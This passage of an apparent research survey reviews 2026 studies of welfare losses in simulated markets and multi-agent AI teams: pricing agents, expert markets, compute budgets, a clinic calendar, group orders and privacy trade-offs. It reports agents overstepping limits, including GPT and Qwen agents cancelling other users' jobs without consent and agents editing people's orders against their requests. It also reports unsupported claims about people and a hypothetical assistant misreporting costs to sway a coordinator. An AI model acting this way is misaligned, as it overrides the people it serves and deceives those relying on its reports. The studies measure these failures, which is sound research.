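The first term is the value the customer doesn't receive, and the second is the overpayment, which the business keeps. Alice's $2 loss from choosing C is all overpayment. If she chooses A, she loses $22 of value but pays $1 less. Reporting the two terms separately would show how much of a loss better assistants could recover for everyone and how much they would only move from sellers to buyers.

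Zhu and Chang (2026) show in *When Guardrails Look Effective* how much this matters when judging a policy. In their simulated hotel market, as in the earlier lamp example, a lower price raises total welfare only if it changes whether a sale happens or what the buyer gets.

Zhu and Chang tested two rules for the platform. One stopped sellers from asking about a buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives, and the other stopped them from making optional extras compulsory. They used two fixed programs as sellers instead of language models, so that they would know exactly how the sellers would behave. The table shows the average effect of applying both rules.

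| Seller | Buyer's surplus | Seller's profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Forces buyers to take extras worth less than they cost | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

The profit-maximising seller was already selling each buyer the most valuable bundle and keeping all the gains, so the rules could not raise total welfare. The other seller had been wasting money on extras, and the rules prevented some of that waste. Measuring only consumer welfare would have made the rules look equally successful in both markets.

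### Customers who do not compete

Bansal and colleagues attribute the welfare loss in their marketplace to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. This fairly describes how an assistant relates to its own user, since each assistant is instructed to maximise its user's utility. It does not settle whether assistants harm one another's users.

In this market they have no obvious way to do so, because the paper describes no limit on tables, stock or contractors' time. If every assistant made the best choice for its own user, total welfare would equal the optimum. Of the types of loss described earlier, coordination failures and the equilibrium loss are both zero, so any loss comes from mistakes.

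A researcher can check whether one user's assistant harms other users by removing it and rerunning the market. The assistant's externality is the other users' total welfare without it minus their total welfare with it. In a market with unlimited stock, this externality should average close to zero over many runs.

Adding a capacity limit can push total welfare below the optimum even when no assistant makes a mistake. Suppose restaurant B has one table left, and a second customer, Ben, also values the right meal at $22 but can only use restaurant B. If Alice's assistant books the table first, Alice gets $12 and Ben gets nothing. If it had chosen C, Alice would have got $10 and Ben $12. The assistant's choice gained Alice $2 but cost Ben $12, leaving the total 45% below the optimum.

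Scarcity also changes what counts as a mistake. Accepting the first suitable proposal is a little wasteful when stock is unlimited, but it may be the best choice for a user who could lose the last table by waiting. A fast assistant harms nobody in the current marketplace, but with limited stock it would take tables from the users of slower assistants. How a mechanism spreads assistants across websites would matter only if stock were limited.

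When customers compete for limited stock, the optimum has to be calculated for all of them together. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a simulation by Aldridge in which shopping agents compete for ten different pairs of headphones, with only one of each available. There are about 3.6 million ways to assign ten products to ten agents, one each, which is few enough for a computer to check them all. The tested allocation method left 15.6% of agents worse off than their fallback, compared with 50.3% under random assignment.

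Customers can also affect one another through information. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) considers a marketplace that uses feedback from earlier customers to suggest caterers, and argues that new search technology may change how this feedback accumulates. For example, if assistants left fewer reviews than people do, later customers would have less information when choosing. Measuring this effect would require a market that runs for many rounds and keeps a record of past purchases.

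### When sellers change their prices

Assistants can also affect other people through prices, if sellers respond to how assistants shop. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) measures this in a simulated car rental market. Six sellers advertised a daily rate of about $70, below their cost of $80, and made up the difference with two fees. One was a refuelling fee, which the renter could avoid only by filling the tank. The other was for an add-on that an assistant could cancel online.

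Half of the 200 simulated renters received an assistant, and a tenth belonged to a group that never had one. The researchers copied each market at the moment the assistants arrived. Some copies continued without assistants, some had assistants but kept the sellers' behaviour fixed, and others had assistants and let sellers change their rates and fees. Every copy used the same renters and the same random draws, so differences between copies showed the effect of the assistants and of the sellers' response.

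With the sellers' behaviour fixed, assistants that could cancel the add-on saved their users $13.70 a day. When sellers could respond, the saving fell to $8.70. $3.70 of that came from making sure the user got a car at all, because renters without one had to take taxis at $120 a day. A study that kept sellers' behaviour fixed would have overstated the lasting benefit by more than half.

Alongside these savings, spending by people without assistants rose by $0.38 a day in the 30 markets with language models (95% confidence interval −$0.60 to $1.30). A version of the market with rule-based agents had predicted an increase of $3.60. Sellers in the language-model markets raised their daily rates by $4.40, but they also cut the fees that people without assistants had been paying.

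This result may not apply to real markets. The simulated renters read the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas field tracking found that 0.1% to 1% of shoppers open a software licence. The effect on people without assistants also varied with the models that ran the sellers and how much the sellers earned from fees before the assistants arrived.

### Experts who know more than their customers

In Magentic Marketplace, the researchers can tell whether a purchase fits as soon as it happens. But customers of doctors, mechanics and financial advisers often don't know whether they needed what they bought. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such markets with GPT-5.1 playing both experts and consumers.

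In each market, four experts competed for four consumers. Every consumer had a problem, equally likely to be small or big, and solving it was worth $10. A cheap treatment cost the expert $2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and solved both. Consumers could also stay away and receive $1.60. With honest treatment, each visit creates $10 − $4 = $6 on average, so the market optimum is $24.

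The researchers ran 600 one-off markets, 50 for each combination of three sets of rules and four instructions to the experts. Without rules, self-interested experts planned to give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, at an average price of about $7. A consumer could then expect 0.5 × $10 − $7 = −$2. The consumers all stayed away, and the market's total welfare was 4 × $1.60 = $6.40.

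Dishonesty explains only part of this collapse. In the standard equilibrium, experts cheat just as much but compete the price down to $3. Each consumer expects to gain $2, so all of them visit, and the market's total is $12. Of the $17.60 lost, $12 would therefore be lost even in equilibrium. The remaining $5.60 was lost because experts charged too much to attract anyone. Any one of them could have cut its price to $3, served all four consumers and earned $4.

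Making experts legally liable for solving the problem brought every consumer into the market. Self-interested experts charged about $8, which left consumers with $2 of the $6 that each visit could create.

In markets without any rules, experts instructed to maximise the combined payoff also attracted nearly all consumers, but they set prices so low that they lost money. These markets would rank among the best on consumer welfare alone, although no real business could survive in them.

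In longer markets of 16 rounds, self-interested experts cut their higher price to between $4 and $6, and almost all consumers visited an expert from the fourth round on. The experts still gave nearly everyone the cheap treatment. At those prices, a consumer could expect between −$1 and $1 from a visit, less than the $1.60 for staying away. But each visit created $3 in total on average, so these mistaken visits lowered consumers' welfare but raised total welfare.

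Erlei and Meub also compared markets in which consumers could recognise individual experts with markets in which they could not. When the experts were self-interested, consumers earned $55 in total over the 16 rounds with recognition and $160 without it. Recognition is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because the experts gave the cheap treatment almost every time in both cases. The markets without recognition probably had more small problems by chance, since they averaged about $15 a round, more than the $12 that cheap treatment can produce on average if half the problems are small.

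### The settings of pricing agents

A researcher cannot assume that a seller agent pursues profit as intended. In a small test by Zhu and Chang, with three buyers and two conversations for each, a stronger instruction to seek profit reduced the seller's average profit from 57.5 to 33.8. The information a seller agent receives can matter more than its stated goal.

*How language model agents reshape price competition*, from October 2026, demonstrates this with two sellers of an identical product. Each unit costs $0.10 to supply and is worth $0.36 to customers, who all buy from the cheaper seller. The researchers ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash under different settings:

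| Settings for both sellers | Average price paid | Customers' share of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| New price every period, using a full record that includes the rival's prices | $0.322 | 15% |
| New price range every 25 periods, using a summary of the seller's own results | $0.113 | 95% |

The wording of the goal does not explain the difference. A third configuration, which updated every 50 periods from a similar summary, had the same profit-seeking instructions as the high-price sellers and also left customers with 95%.

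To find out which settings mattered, the researchers changed them one at a time in a second market, where products differed and customers could decline to buy. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each cut the rise in prices above the equilibrium level by about half. Asking for a range of prices with probabilities, instead of a single price, did not lower prices. High prices also reduced total welfare in this market, because some customers stopped buying. Total welfare was 12.9% below its equilibrium level when sellers set a new price every period from the full record, and 0.8% below it with the 50-period configuration.

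In the first market, total welfare was the same under every setting because every customer bought a unit at any price up to $0.36. When the sellers kept prices high, customers lost 85% of the possible gains. They could not have prevented this loss by shopping better, because they already always chose the cheaper seller.

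## Comparing separate assistants with one shared agent

Comparing a population of assistants with the optimum shows how much their users lose in total. To measure how much of that loss comes from giving each user a separate assistant, a researcher can give the same requests to one coordinator running on the same model and see how much of the loss remains.

Paliskara and colleagues made this comparison in 77 scenarios with up to five models. The scenarios cover four settings: a shared compute budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. In each scenario, the researchers gave the users' requests to:

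- a coordinator, which received all of them
- a messaging team, in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could write to one another
- a silent team, in which each user had a separate agent but the agents could not send messages

Each scenario ran 20 times under each arrangement by default. The exceptions were silent teams in the clinic, which had five runs, and group orders and bookings, which had 50 or 100 depending on the model. All the scenarios except the three merge-queue ones make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

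### The compute budget

One of the 25 compute-budget scenarios has four researchers, whose jobs start by themselves in the evening:

| Researcher | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the researcher tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 tests | 72 million | Monday's launch review depends on them |
| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | They are for a paper, and the later ones add less |
| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as you need |
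| Rosa | 1 two-stage build | 90 million | Friday is fine |

The jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. If no agent intervenes, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, when each of the 90 single-stage jobs is about a third done. Unfinished jobs earn nothing. Stopping Omar's and Rosa's jobs at the start would leave enough tokens for all of Nadia's and five of Viktor's. Omar and Rosa have already agreed to give way, so their agents could stop the jobs without going against their wishes, but someone has to do it early.

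Averaged over the scenarios, the optimum divides up as follows:

| Percentage points of the optimum | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost even by the coordinator | 36 | 68 |
| Further loss with separate agents that can message | 34 | 20 |
| Further loss when they cannot message | 23 | 10 |
| Achieved by the silent team | 7 | 2 |

For Opus, messaging closed 23 points of the 57-point gap between the silent team and the coordinator. Separation seems to lower Opus's score by more points than Sonnet's, but by a smaller share of the coordinator's score. The Opus messaging team kept 47% of its coordinator's score, while the Sonnet team kept 38%.

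The coordinator's 36-point loss measures more than its mistakes. Its instructions ended with a request to do its best for everyone, but the optimum is the plan with the highest total value, even if that plan leaves some users with nothing. A coordinator that shared the budget more evenly would lose points for doing so.

The researchers chose the value of each job themselves, so they checked whether the result depended on those values. They rescored the same runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the jobs in the same order of priority. With the original values, the coordinator beat the messaging team in 102 of the 122 combinations of model and scenario. In 95% of the random sets, the count for any one model changed by at most two scenarios. This is good evidence that the coordinator usually does better, but it does not establish by how much. The researchers also discarded about a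 fifth of the Opus messaging runs, including every run of three scenarios, because of repeated errors from the model provider that single agents rarely hit.

### Teams in which few agents act

As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that attempted any action fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. In 96% of the sixteen-agent runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, no agent attempted any action in the last third of the run. Scores were lower in runs where fewer agents took part, and especially in runs where more of the budget went to unfinished jobs. These are only associations, since the larger teams also faced different scenarios.

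Self-interest does not explain this inactivity well. Any agent could cancel any job, so an agent that cared only about its own user could have cancelled competing jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Claude Sonnet 5 and zero for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 also classified which cases lacked consent, and the researchers did not check its classifications against human judgements.

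Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Cancelling an unimportant job frees tokens for a more important one, whether or not the cancelled job's owner agrees. A study that reports only total welfare would therefore count these takeovers as good coordination.

The researchers also tried adding a lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. Every version of the lead raised scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 points. With four or eight users, leads told to rank jobs strictly by value per token beat the coordinator. But all the leads, unlike the coordinator, were told to spend the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, so the comparison cannot show that a team with a lead is better than a single agent. For Sonnet, the result for one of the two versions of the value-ranking lead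 is also based on only 273 of 500 planned runs, because provider errors spoiled the rest.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in teams that had no competing users. A project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the others at $500 each already costs $1,445 per patient.

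With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole program for harmful results, and more likely to ignore or explain away the problems they saw. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable fix combined a written safety specification with one coder authorized to change any part of the program.

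Srinivasan and colleagues also told some single agents that they were responsible for safety, to check whether the fix was more than a reminder to care about safety. The tests of a lead in the compute budget had no such control.

### The merge queue

In the merge-queue setting, four users each want a software fix merged before a release deadline. Every fix must pass automated tests, which run on one or two shared machines, and there is not enough time to test them all. With Opus 5, messaging teams merged fixes worth 81% of the best plan's value, while coordinators reached 92%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 93%.

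Of any two fixes a team merged, the more valuable one went first only 19% to 49% of the time, no better than a random order. Coordinators put the more valuable fix first 97% to 100% of the time. The agents on the teams did have a common goal, since each was instructed in its notes to help merge the most valuable set of fixes and let the least critical one slip.

In the hardest scenario, one machine has 105 minutes for 130 minutes of tests. The researchers tried several fixes there:

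| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Messaging team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team with a written charter and no lead | 81% | 58% |
| Agents told the priority order | 97% | 67% |
| Agents told the order and told to drop the last fix | 83% | 95% |
| Lead and agents told the order | 45% | 67% |
| Lead and agents told the order, and lead told to drop the last fix | 95% | 96% |

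Adding a coordinator without guidance made things worse. Telling Opus agents the priority order was enough, while Sonnet agents also needed an explicit instruction to drop the last fix. That instruction appeared to harm Opus, but this may be chance, since each result involving the priority order comes from only four or five runs. The coordinator never received the priority order, so these results show the value of a clear priority list more than the value of a team.

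### The clinic

The clinic's calendar is full, so an agent can book an urgent patient for the same day only by moving someone's routine appointment. A case counts as a success if the urgent patient has a booking by the deadline and the displaced patient has a new one. The teams had 17 to 52 agents, one for each caller.

In half of the 24 scenarios, each patient gives all the important facts in one call. In the other half, the facts are spread over two to five calls. For example, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, calls to postpone next week's blood test. More than an hour later, his daughter calls about her inhaler and mentions to a different agent that her father has just started an antibiotic. The two drugs interact, so he needs the test today.

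| Model | Together: coordinator | Together: team | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

When the facts arrive together, the coordinator's lead over the messaging team shrinks from 36 points to 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 25 points to almost nothing for Terra. Most of the coordinator's advantage with these two models therefore comes from having all the facts in one place.

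Opus 5 is different, with a gap of 12 to 14 points either way. In 80% of the cases where its teams missed a scattered patient, some agent had every relevant fact by the end, and in 57% the agent handling the patient had them by its last action. Most of the agents that knew enough but didn't make the booking put the patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet agents more often offered something else, such as a place on the waiting list or advice on self-care.

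Opus teams did worse in the clinic when they could send messages. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, silent teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases and messaging teams in 69.5%. The silent teams' result is close to the coordinator's average of 84%, although it rests on only five runs per scenario. Silent agents could still read the shared calendar and patient notes. Sending a message also ended an agent's turn, which may have delayed bookings. Researchers cannot assume that a messaging channel helps, since it added 23 points for Opus in the compute budget but took away more than 11 in the clinic.

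Better instructions fixed most of the failures. The researchers told every agent not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information regardless of who supplied it, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet teams. Both teams then outperformed the coordinators, which scored 84.3% and 74.2% without the new instructions. The coordinators had also been missing patients, so the same instructions might have helped them.

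Two features of the clinic limit what it can show about personal assistants. The researchers screened the scenarios during development so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80% success, which favours problems that one agent can handle. Each agent also acted as one of the clinic's own desks and followed a procedure that gave appointments to the sickest patients. An assistant that served only its user might refuse to give up that user's appointment, which could make the losses larger.

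### Group orders and bookings

In the last setting, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people order food or book a restaurant or trip together. One person in each group makes a special request, and a run succeeds if the final order or booking respects it. For example, Darius has coeliac disease and asks his colleagues not to spend their shared $92 on an expensive gluten-free dish for him, because two plain side dishes will do. An order that respects this comes to $91.90.

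With Opus 5, the coordinator honoured the request in 88% of runs and the messaging team in 44%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%. Silent teams rarely honoured it. These rates measure whether one person got what they asked for, not the group's total welfare, so a researcher should not average them with the results from the compute budget or the merge queue.

Much of the problem was timing, since an agent could place the order before reading its messages. In 94% to 99% of completed orders, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request arrived in time in only 47% to 67%. Late delivery does not explain every failure, because even when the request arrived in time, the outcome respected it only 56% to 68% of the time. When it did not arrive in time, the rate was 19% to 36%.

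In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent also changed another person's order against that person's request, for example by adding a dish they had declined. In over half of the Claude runs, an agent made an unsupported claim about somebody. Claude Opus 5 judged these claims, again without a check against human judgement. The researchers did not show that either behaviour caused the failures.

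To test fixes, they reran messaging-team runs that had failed:

| Change in the rerun | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Many runs succeeded the second time with no change, so the first row is the right baseline. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages added 28 points over that baseline for Opus and 32 for Sonnet. The lead made no clear difference, since a lead can also place an order too early.

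Written rules helped less than the block did. In new runs, house rules about consulting others raised success from 44% to 58% for Opus and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet. One rule told agents to get approval before changing someone else's items, but agents still made more than 90% of the harmful edits to other people's items before receiving any message from the owner's agent.

### Pooled information or a single decision-maker

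A coordinator differs from a team mainly in that it has everyone's information and makes all the decisions. The clinic results suggest that having the information matters most for some models, while making all the decisions matters most for others. Two further studies change the information without changing who decides.

In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) kept one agent in charge of 18 customer-service tasks. The agent reached the company's records and tools through either one colleague or six. Each of the six was responsible for a different part, which the agent had to discover. All four models succeeded less often with six colleagues, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero for two of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate with six colleagues, at 65%. This was 11 points lower than with one colleague,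 but the interval included zero.

Scattered information can therefore cause losses even when only one agent represents a user. Finding information was harder in the test than in most offices, because the simulated colleagues never said who else to ask.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, kept the decisions separate but gave agents more information about one another. In one test, two agents traded goods, each trying to maximise its own gain. Each agent knew either how the other ranked the goods or exactly how much the other valued them. Knowing exact values rather than rankings raised total gains from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum for Claude Sonnet 5, but lowered them from 97.7% to 90.8% for GPT-6 Sol.

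In one example, two Sonnet 5 agents made the best possible trade, two units for two, when they knew only the rankings. When they knew the exact values, one agent got two units for one. That agent gained more, but the pair's total fell by a quarter.

The effect was larger in an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Moving from rankings to exact values lowered Claude Opus 5.5's result from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum, because buyers and sellers held out for better prices and missed trades that would have benefited both. Giving every assistant all the information therefore does not replace a coordinator when the assistants compete.

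A study can separate the value of shared information from the value of a single decision-maker by adding a team whose agents all start with every user's request. Comparing this team with the ordinary team shows the first, and comparing it with the coordinator shows the second. If the study gives the team instructions to improve its performance, it should give the coordinator the same instructions.

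Even then, the gap would not be an equilibrium loss. Paliskara and colleagues did not calculate equilibria, and many of their agents had users who were willing to wait or instructions to help the group. Their results mostly reflect mistakes and failures to coordinate, so they are weak evidence of how much users would lose if every assistant competed skilfully for its own user.

### The cost in privacy and loyalty

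A coordinator's welfare score doesn't account for the privacy users give up. To order dinner, the coordinator could read health notes about Darius and his colleagues, while each agent in the messaging team could read only its own user's notes and what the other agents shared.

Protecting confidential information is difficult for an agent that serves several people. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models that controlled access to confidential records while some users tried to trick them into granting access. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 out of 100 over ten rounds of conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy overall, but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information.

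An agent that serves several people will also disappoint some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in following the correct instructions dropped from 94.2% to 86.8% when users' requests conflicted. The benchmark settles such conflicts partly by seniority, so the correct response can be to obey the chief executive and refuse an engineer, who might then prefer a separate assistant.

Separate assistants can keep more information private than one shared agent can, but they need to reveal some of it to coordinate. The calendar benchmark by Zou and colleagues measures this trade-off. Five agents schedule five meetings, each with three participants, and may have to move existing appointments to make room. In half of the 90 tasks, some appointments are more disruptive to move than others.

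The researchers measured privacy loss by how far other agents' beliefs about each calendar slot moved from a starting point of 50% likely to be busy. They also ran four fixed protocols that use no language model. For the tasks with varied costs, the results were:

| What participants tell the organiser | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of every slot | 100% | 0.32 | 12.4 |
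| A score for each slot in a broad set of offers | 99% | 0.46 | 23.6 |
| Whether one proposed slot is possible | 63% | 3.64 | 0.1 |
| A score for each slot in a narrow set of offers | 49% | 2.08 | 0.0 |

The first protocol works much like a coordinator for a single meeting, since one participant learns all the costs and picks the slot with the lowest cost. When participants revealed almost nothing, between a third and a half of meetings went unscheduled. But revealing more does not always help, because the second protocol lost more privacy than the first and did slightly worse.

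Language-model agents scheduled 77% to 84% of meetings in the same tasks. The researchers estimated these agents' privacy loss differently, by asking them what they had learned, so those figures are comparable only with one another. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.4 Mini both scheduled about 77% of meetings, but Llama had a lower privacy loss (3.5 versus 4.6) and a much lower avoidable cost (0.24 versus 1.49). Llama also spread the burden more evenly, which suggests that privacy and good schedules do not always conflict.

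The difference seems to come from what the agents withheld. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its availability at least as often as the other models, but it mentioned its costs or constraints in only 6.3% of cases, compared with 29.2% for the others. It may partly have been following its instructions, which told agents not to share their cost functions and to describe difficulties only in general terms. To schedule a meeting well, an assistant needs to say that an appointment is hard to move, but not that it is with a doctor. None of the models revealed such private reasons.

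The benchmark assumes that assistants report honestly, but a loyal assistant may have reason not to. Suppose a meeting could go in either of two slots. The first would reduce only Ana's welfare, by 2, and the second only Ben's, by 3. An organiser who knows this picks the first. If Ana's assistant reports that the first slot would reduce her welfare by 5, the organiser picks the second, so Ana avoids a loss of 2 but Ben loses 3. A coordinator can be manipulated in the same way whenever it relies on users to say how much their own requests matter.

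## Increasing the number of agents and runs

Most of the experiments described so far had fewer than twenty agents in each population, while a popular online service may deal with thousands of assistants. Results from a few small groups often don't carry over to populations of that size, although small groups are less expensive to simulate.

### Why small groups mislead

In the shared-resource game, equilibrium welfare is 4n/(n+1)² of the optimum, so a researcher who tested only four users would see 64% and miss the fall to 6% with 64 users. The formula assumes equilibrium, and language-model agents can also change their behavior with group size in ways that no formula predicts.

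In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied populations of two to about 10,000 agents that had to agree on a word. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose one of two words, and both gained if their choices matched. In small groups, a word that got ahead early by chance usually won. Larger groups settled on one particular word more reliably, and above a certain size, chance stopped mattering and nearly all kinds of population always chose that word. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For one pair of words, GPT-4o populations chose the favoured word in 63% of runs at the smallest of four sizes and in every run at the largest. In one case, individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

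Neither word was better, so this game does not measure lost welfare. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) comes closer, because it covers a guessing game in which groups could do well or badly. Players learned only how the whole group had done. Larger groups did worse, and the decline was often steeper for language models than for people. Some people, but no language-model agents, kept the same guess for an entire game. This left fewer players for the others to adjust to, and more people did it in larger groups.

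Some behaviour is similar in small and large groups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely an agent was to adopt an opinion, given how many others held it, in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. The relationship had the same shape at every size, and the majority's influence was about as strong or slightly stronger in larger groups. Researchers may therefore be able to use a fairly small group to measure how one agent responds to the opinions of others, even if a larger group would end up in a different state.

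### What large populations cost

According to Paliskara and colleagues, running MAMUBench once with every arrangement takes about 5.4 billion tokens, including 3.4 billion for Opus 5 messaging teams, and about 370 hours if the scenarios run one after another. Twenty repetitions would take about 108 billion tokens and about ten months. Running scenarios in parallel would shorten the time but use just as many tokens.

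How fast time and token use grow depends on what the agents read. In the simulated economy of *AgentEconomist* (2026), both grew roughly in proportion to the number of households. But if each of n agents sends one message to every other agent, there are n(n − 1) messages to read, which is 12 for four agents, 240 for 16 and 4,032 for 64.

Simulating simple choices costs much less than simulating office work. For *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) ran 104 simulations of 20 agents each, along with several smaller tests, for $138.76. Together, these used 18.8 million tokens, less than half as many as an average MAMUBench scenario.

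### Three ways to save

The first option is to have a model write a strategy once, as a program. The program can then play any number of rounds using almost no compute, and people can inspect it before running it. It can react to other players only in ways the model wrote into it, so it cannot interpret an unexpected message or devise a new approach partway through.

Flint and colleagues used a related shortcut. They recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for every memory an agent could have, then drew choices from this table instead of calling the model. The results closely matched those from direct calls. This works only in very simple settings because the table grows quickly. With a memory of five encounters, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible full memories if agents choose between two words, but ten billion if they choose among ten.

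The second option is to let one agent represent many users. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) uses a single agent for each group of similar travellers, so 10,000 drivers in four groups would need only four agents. Each agent stores the exact proportions in which its group's traffic divides among the routes, such as 50% on each of two routes. Each day the agent names the routes to use more, and a fixed rule adjusts the proportions. If the agent named one route that had half of the traffic, a step of 20% would raise that route's share to 0.8 × 50% + 20% = 60%.

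Using a representative agent removes the random differences between individuals, which can cause the loss a researcher wants to measure. In the last round of the server experiment, a representative agent could reach the optimum of eight jobs by splitting its requests seven to two, while separate agents choosing independently with the same probabilities would average at most 7.40 jobs.

Sun and Li's rule also makes the steps smaller over time, so the traffic has to settle. When they let the model set the proportions itself, traffic kept fluctuating and did not reliably approach equilibrium. If deployed assistants fluctuate the same way, a simulation with shrinking steps will not show the resulting delays.

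The third option is to use a smaller model. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 1,000 workers who choose their hours under a changing tax system, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on eight graphics cards. With 1,000 workers, the simulation ran at about 54 decisions a second, so one step took about 19 seconds, and a run of 3,000 steps, the usual length in the main experiments, would take about 15.5 hours. The same run with 100 workers would take 3.4 hours.

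This result is about computing speed. Karten and colleagues reported no welfare figures for 1,000 workers, and their main experiments had at most 100.

A smaller, cheaper model may also behave differently, which can change a study's findings. In the same tax simulation, Llama 3.1 8B reached 90% of the maximum welfare and GPT-4o reached 98%. The difference was larger in Qian's research, where agents running on a 1.5-billion-parameter model scattered as if at random, while Claude Opus 4.8 agents in the same setting gathered in one place.

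### Three dilemmas with hundreds of agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies three social dilemmas using strategies written as code. Each game lasts 20 rounds. In every round, each of the n players cooperates or defects, knowing only how many cooperated in the previous round.

- Public goods: as in the earlier example, contributions double and all players share them. If c players contribute, each player gets 2c/n, plus 1 for keeping its own point.
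- Collective risk: a player who refuses to contribute keeps 1 point. If at least half of the players contribute, everyone also gets 2 points.
- Common resource: the players harvest a stock S that starts at 4 units per player. A restrained player takes S/(2n) and a greedy one takes S/n. What is left, R, then grows by 2R(1 − R/K), where K is the starting stock, but never beyond K. If everyone shows restraint, half of the stock remains and grows back completely. If everyone is greedy in the first round, nothing is left for the other 19.

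The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies with either a "selfish" or a "collective" attitude. They used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "opportunistic" for selfish and "altruistic" for collective, to avoid depending on one word. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The researchers replaced programs that crashed but kept those that played badly. This gave 512 strategies for every combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total. Generating them took one to two days, and each of the main analyses took a few hours on one server.

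One typical selfish strategy from GPT defects in the first and last rounds. In between, it cooperates only after at least half of its opponents have cooperated for two rounds in a row, and it defects permanently after two consecutive bad rounds.

The first welfare test mixed one model's selfish and collective strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with 200 random draws for each mixture. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, while GPT's groups came close to the worst possible result when most strategies were selfish. In the common-resource game, Gemini's groups of four did well with any mixture, but its groups of 64 reached a normalised efficiency of only 50% even when every strategy was collective. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies still did well at that size. A developer who tested only groups of four would have considered Gemini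 the safest choice for this game.

### When users copy one another

The second test let users change their assistants. Each of 512 simulated users had a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users played four games each in random groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then looked at one other user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the other user's payoff minus their own, on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal payoffs the chance of copying was 50%, and with a lead of 0.5 it was 62%. A few users also changed their model or attitude at random. Anyone who changed received a new strategy from the matching set.

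Willis and colleagues ran this process 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. The table shows average welfare over the last 100 generations. Willis and colleagues reported normalised efficiency, and the corresponding shares of the optimum can be calculated from it using the payoff rules.

| Game | Normalised efficiency, groups of 4 | Normalised efficiency, groups of 64 | Share of optimum, groups of 4 | Share of optimum, groups of 64 |
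|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 83% | 52% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 70% | 39% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 92% | 23% |

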